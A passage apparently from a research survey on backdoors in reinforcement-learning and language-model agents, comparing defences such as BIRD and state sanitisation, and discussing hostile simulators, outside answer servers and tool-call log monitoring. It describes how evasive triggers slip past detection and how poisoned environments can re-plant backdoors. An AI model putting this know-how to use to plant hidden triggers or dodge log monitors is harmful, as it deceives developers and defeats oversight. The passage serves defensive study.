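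*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for the trigger instead. Poisoned rewards train an agent's value network to predict a high return when the trigger is present, so BIRD looks for a small change to the observations that raises the network's estimate. It then applies this change in the clean environment and treats the agent as backdoored if its actual reward collapses. To remove the backdoor, BIRD resets the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger and retrains the agent with that trigger present and unpoisoned rewards.

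Chen and colleagues compared several defences against TrojDRL. The table gives average game scores:

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Q\*bert, no trigger | Q\*bert, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 8 | 13,488 | 150 |
| Training in the clean environment | 317 | 11 | 13,151 | 173 |
| State sanitisation | 142 | 140 | 4,941 | 6,180 |
| BIRD | 320 | 269 | 13,389 | 12,694 |

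Sanitisation weakened the backdoor but cut the agent's normal score by more than half. BIRD restored most of the performance lost to the backdoor and reduced the normal score only slightly. It was less reliable at detecting which agents had backdoors. On a scale where 1 means no missed backdoors and no false alarms, it scored 1 in one cooperative game but 0.67 in one two-player game.

Both defences depend on particular properties of the trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) found that a trigger resembling normal observations passes through the sanitisation filter. Rathbun and colleagues, citing *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write that evasive triggers easily break both defences.

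BIRD's search for higher value may also fail against newer attacks. In SleeperNets, a triggered situation is worth at most 1 point, even where the ordinary situation is worth 99, so the search would lead away from the trigger. In Daze, an agent that takes the target action returns to its earlier situation, so the trigger should hardly change the estimated value. These are deductions from how the attacks work, not experimental results.

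A hostile environment causes a more basic problem, because the defender's reference data comes from the attacker. If a Daze simulator shows the trigger at 0.3% of steps and the defender records 32,768 observations, the number used in one of the Breakout experiments, about 98 of them would contain the trigger. The filter would probably treat it as normal variation. Retraining with BIRD in the same simulator could plant the backdoor again.

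The experiments in all three papers used game-playing or control agents, not language models. Applying either method to text would not be straightforward. A text trigger uses the same vocabulary as ordinary prompts, so it may not stand out in a direction that a filter could safely remove. BIRD's main version needs a value network, which PPO has but GRPO lacks.

### Securing environments and tools

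Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators that are open source or built in-house, so that developers can inspect the code for malicious behaviour. They describe this as an immediate precaution, acknowledge that it can fail, and do not test it. Daze can run as a small wrapper around a benign simulator. A reviewer might notice the wrapper unless the attacker disguised it as deliberate random variation. Developers also cannot review the code of a website or tool that runs on someone else's server.

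Against attacks that rely on an outside server, a developer can restrict which servers the model may contact during training. That would have cut off Lai and colleagues' answer server, though this is inferred from how the attack works rather than measured. The restriction would not stop an attack inside an environment package that runs on the developer's own machines, and it is hard to apply when the task is to browse the live web.

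Logs of tool calls could reveal an attack that the restrictions miss. Counting calls by destination should expose server calls as frequent as those in Lai and colleagues' main experiments. A backdoor with a rare trigger would add far fewer calls, so a developer might also need to compare calls across different kinds of prompt. Lai and colleagues suggest having a person check the logs for unusual calls, but this is also untested. Rathbun and colleagues expect that developers defending against Daze will need new methods to find correlations between triggers, target actions and the punishments that follow, without too many false alarms.

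In a related experiment, *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) used 1,198 logs from agents at work rather than in training. The agents were built on six language models, and half the logs showed malicious behaviour. Simple classifiers used 51 features, such as timing, the order of tool calls and the amount of data returned. They were 92.7% accurate on logs from the model whose logs they had trained on, but 49.2% accurate on logs from other models, about the same as guessing. Training on logs from all six models, with each log labelled by model, raised accuracy to 90.6%.

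Those figures probably overstate how well the method would detect a trained backdoor. Sanna imitated backdoors by putting malicious examples in the prompt or replacing the agent's tools, rather than planting them through training. The study also required every malicious log to differ measurably from normal ones on at least two features, which excluded the attacks that would have been hardest to detect.
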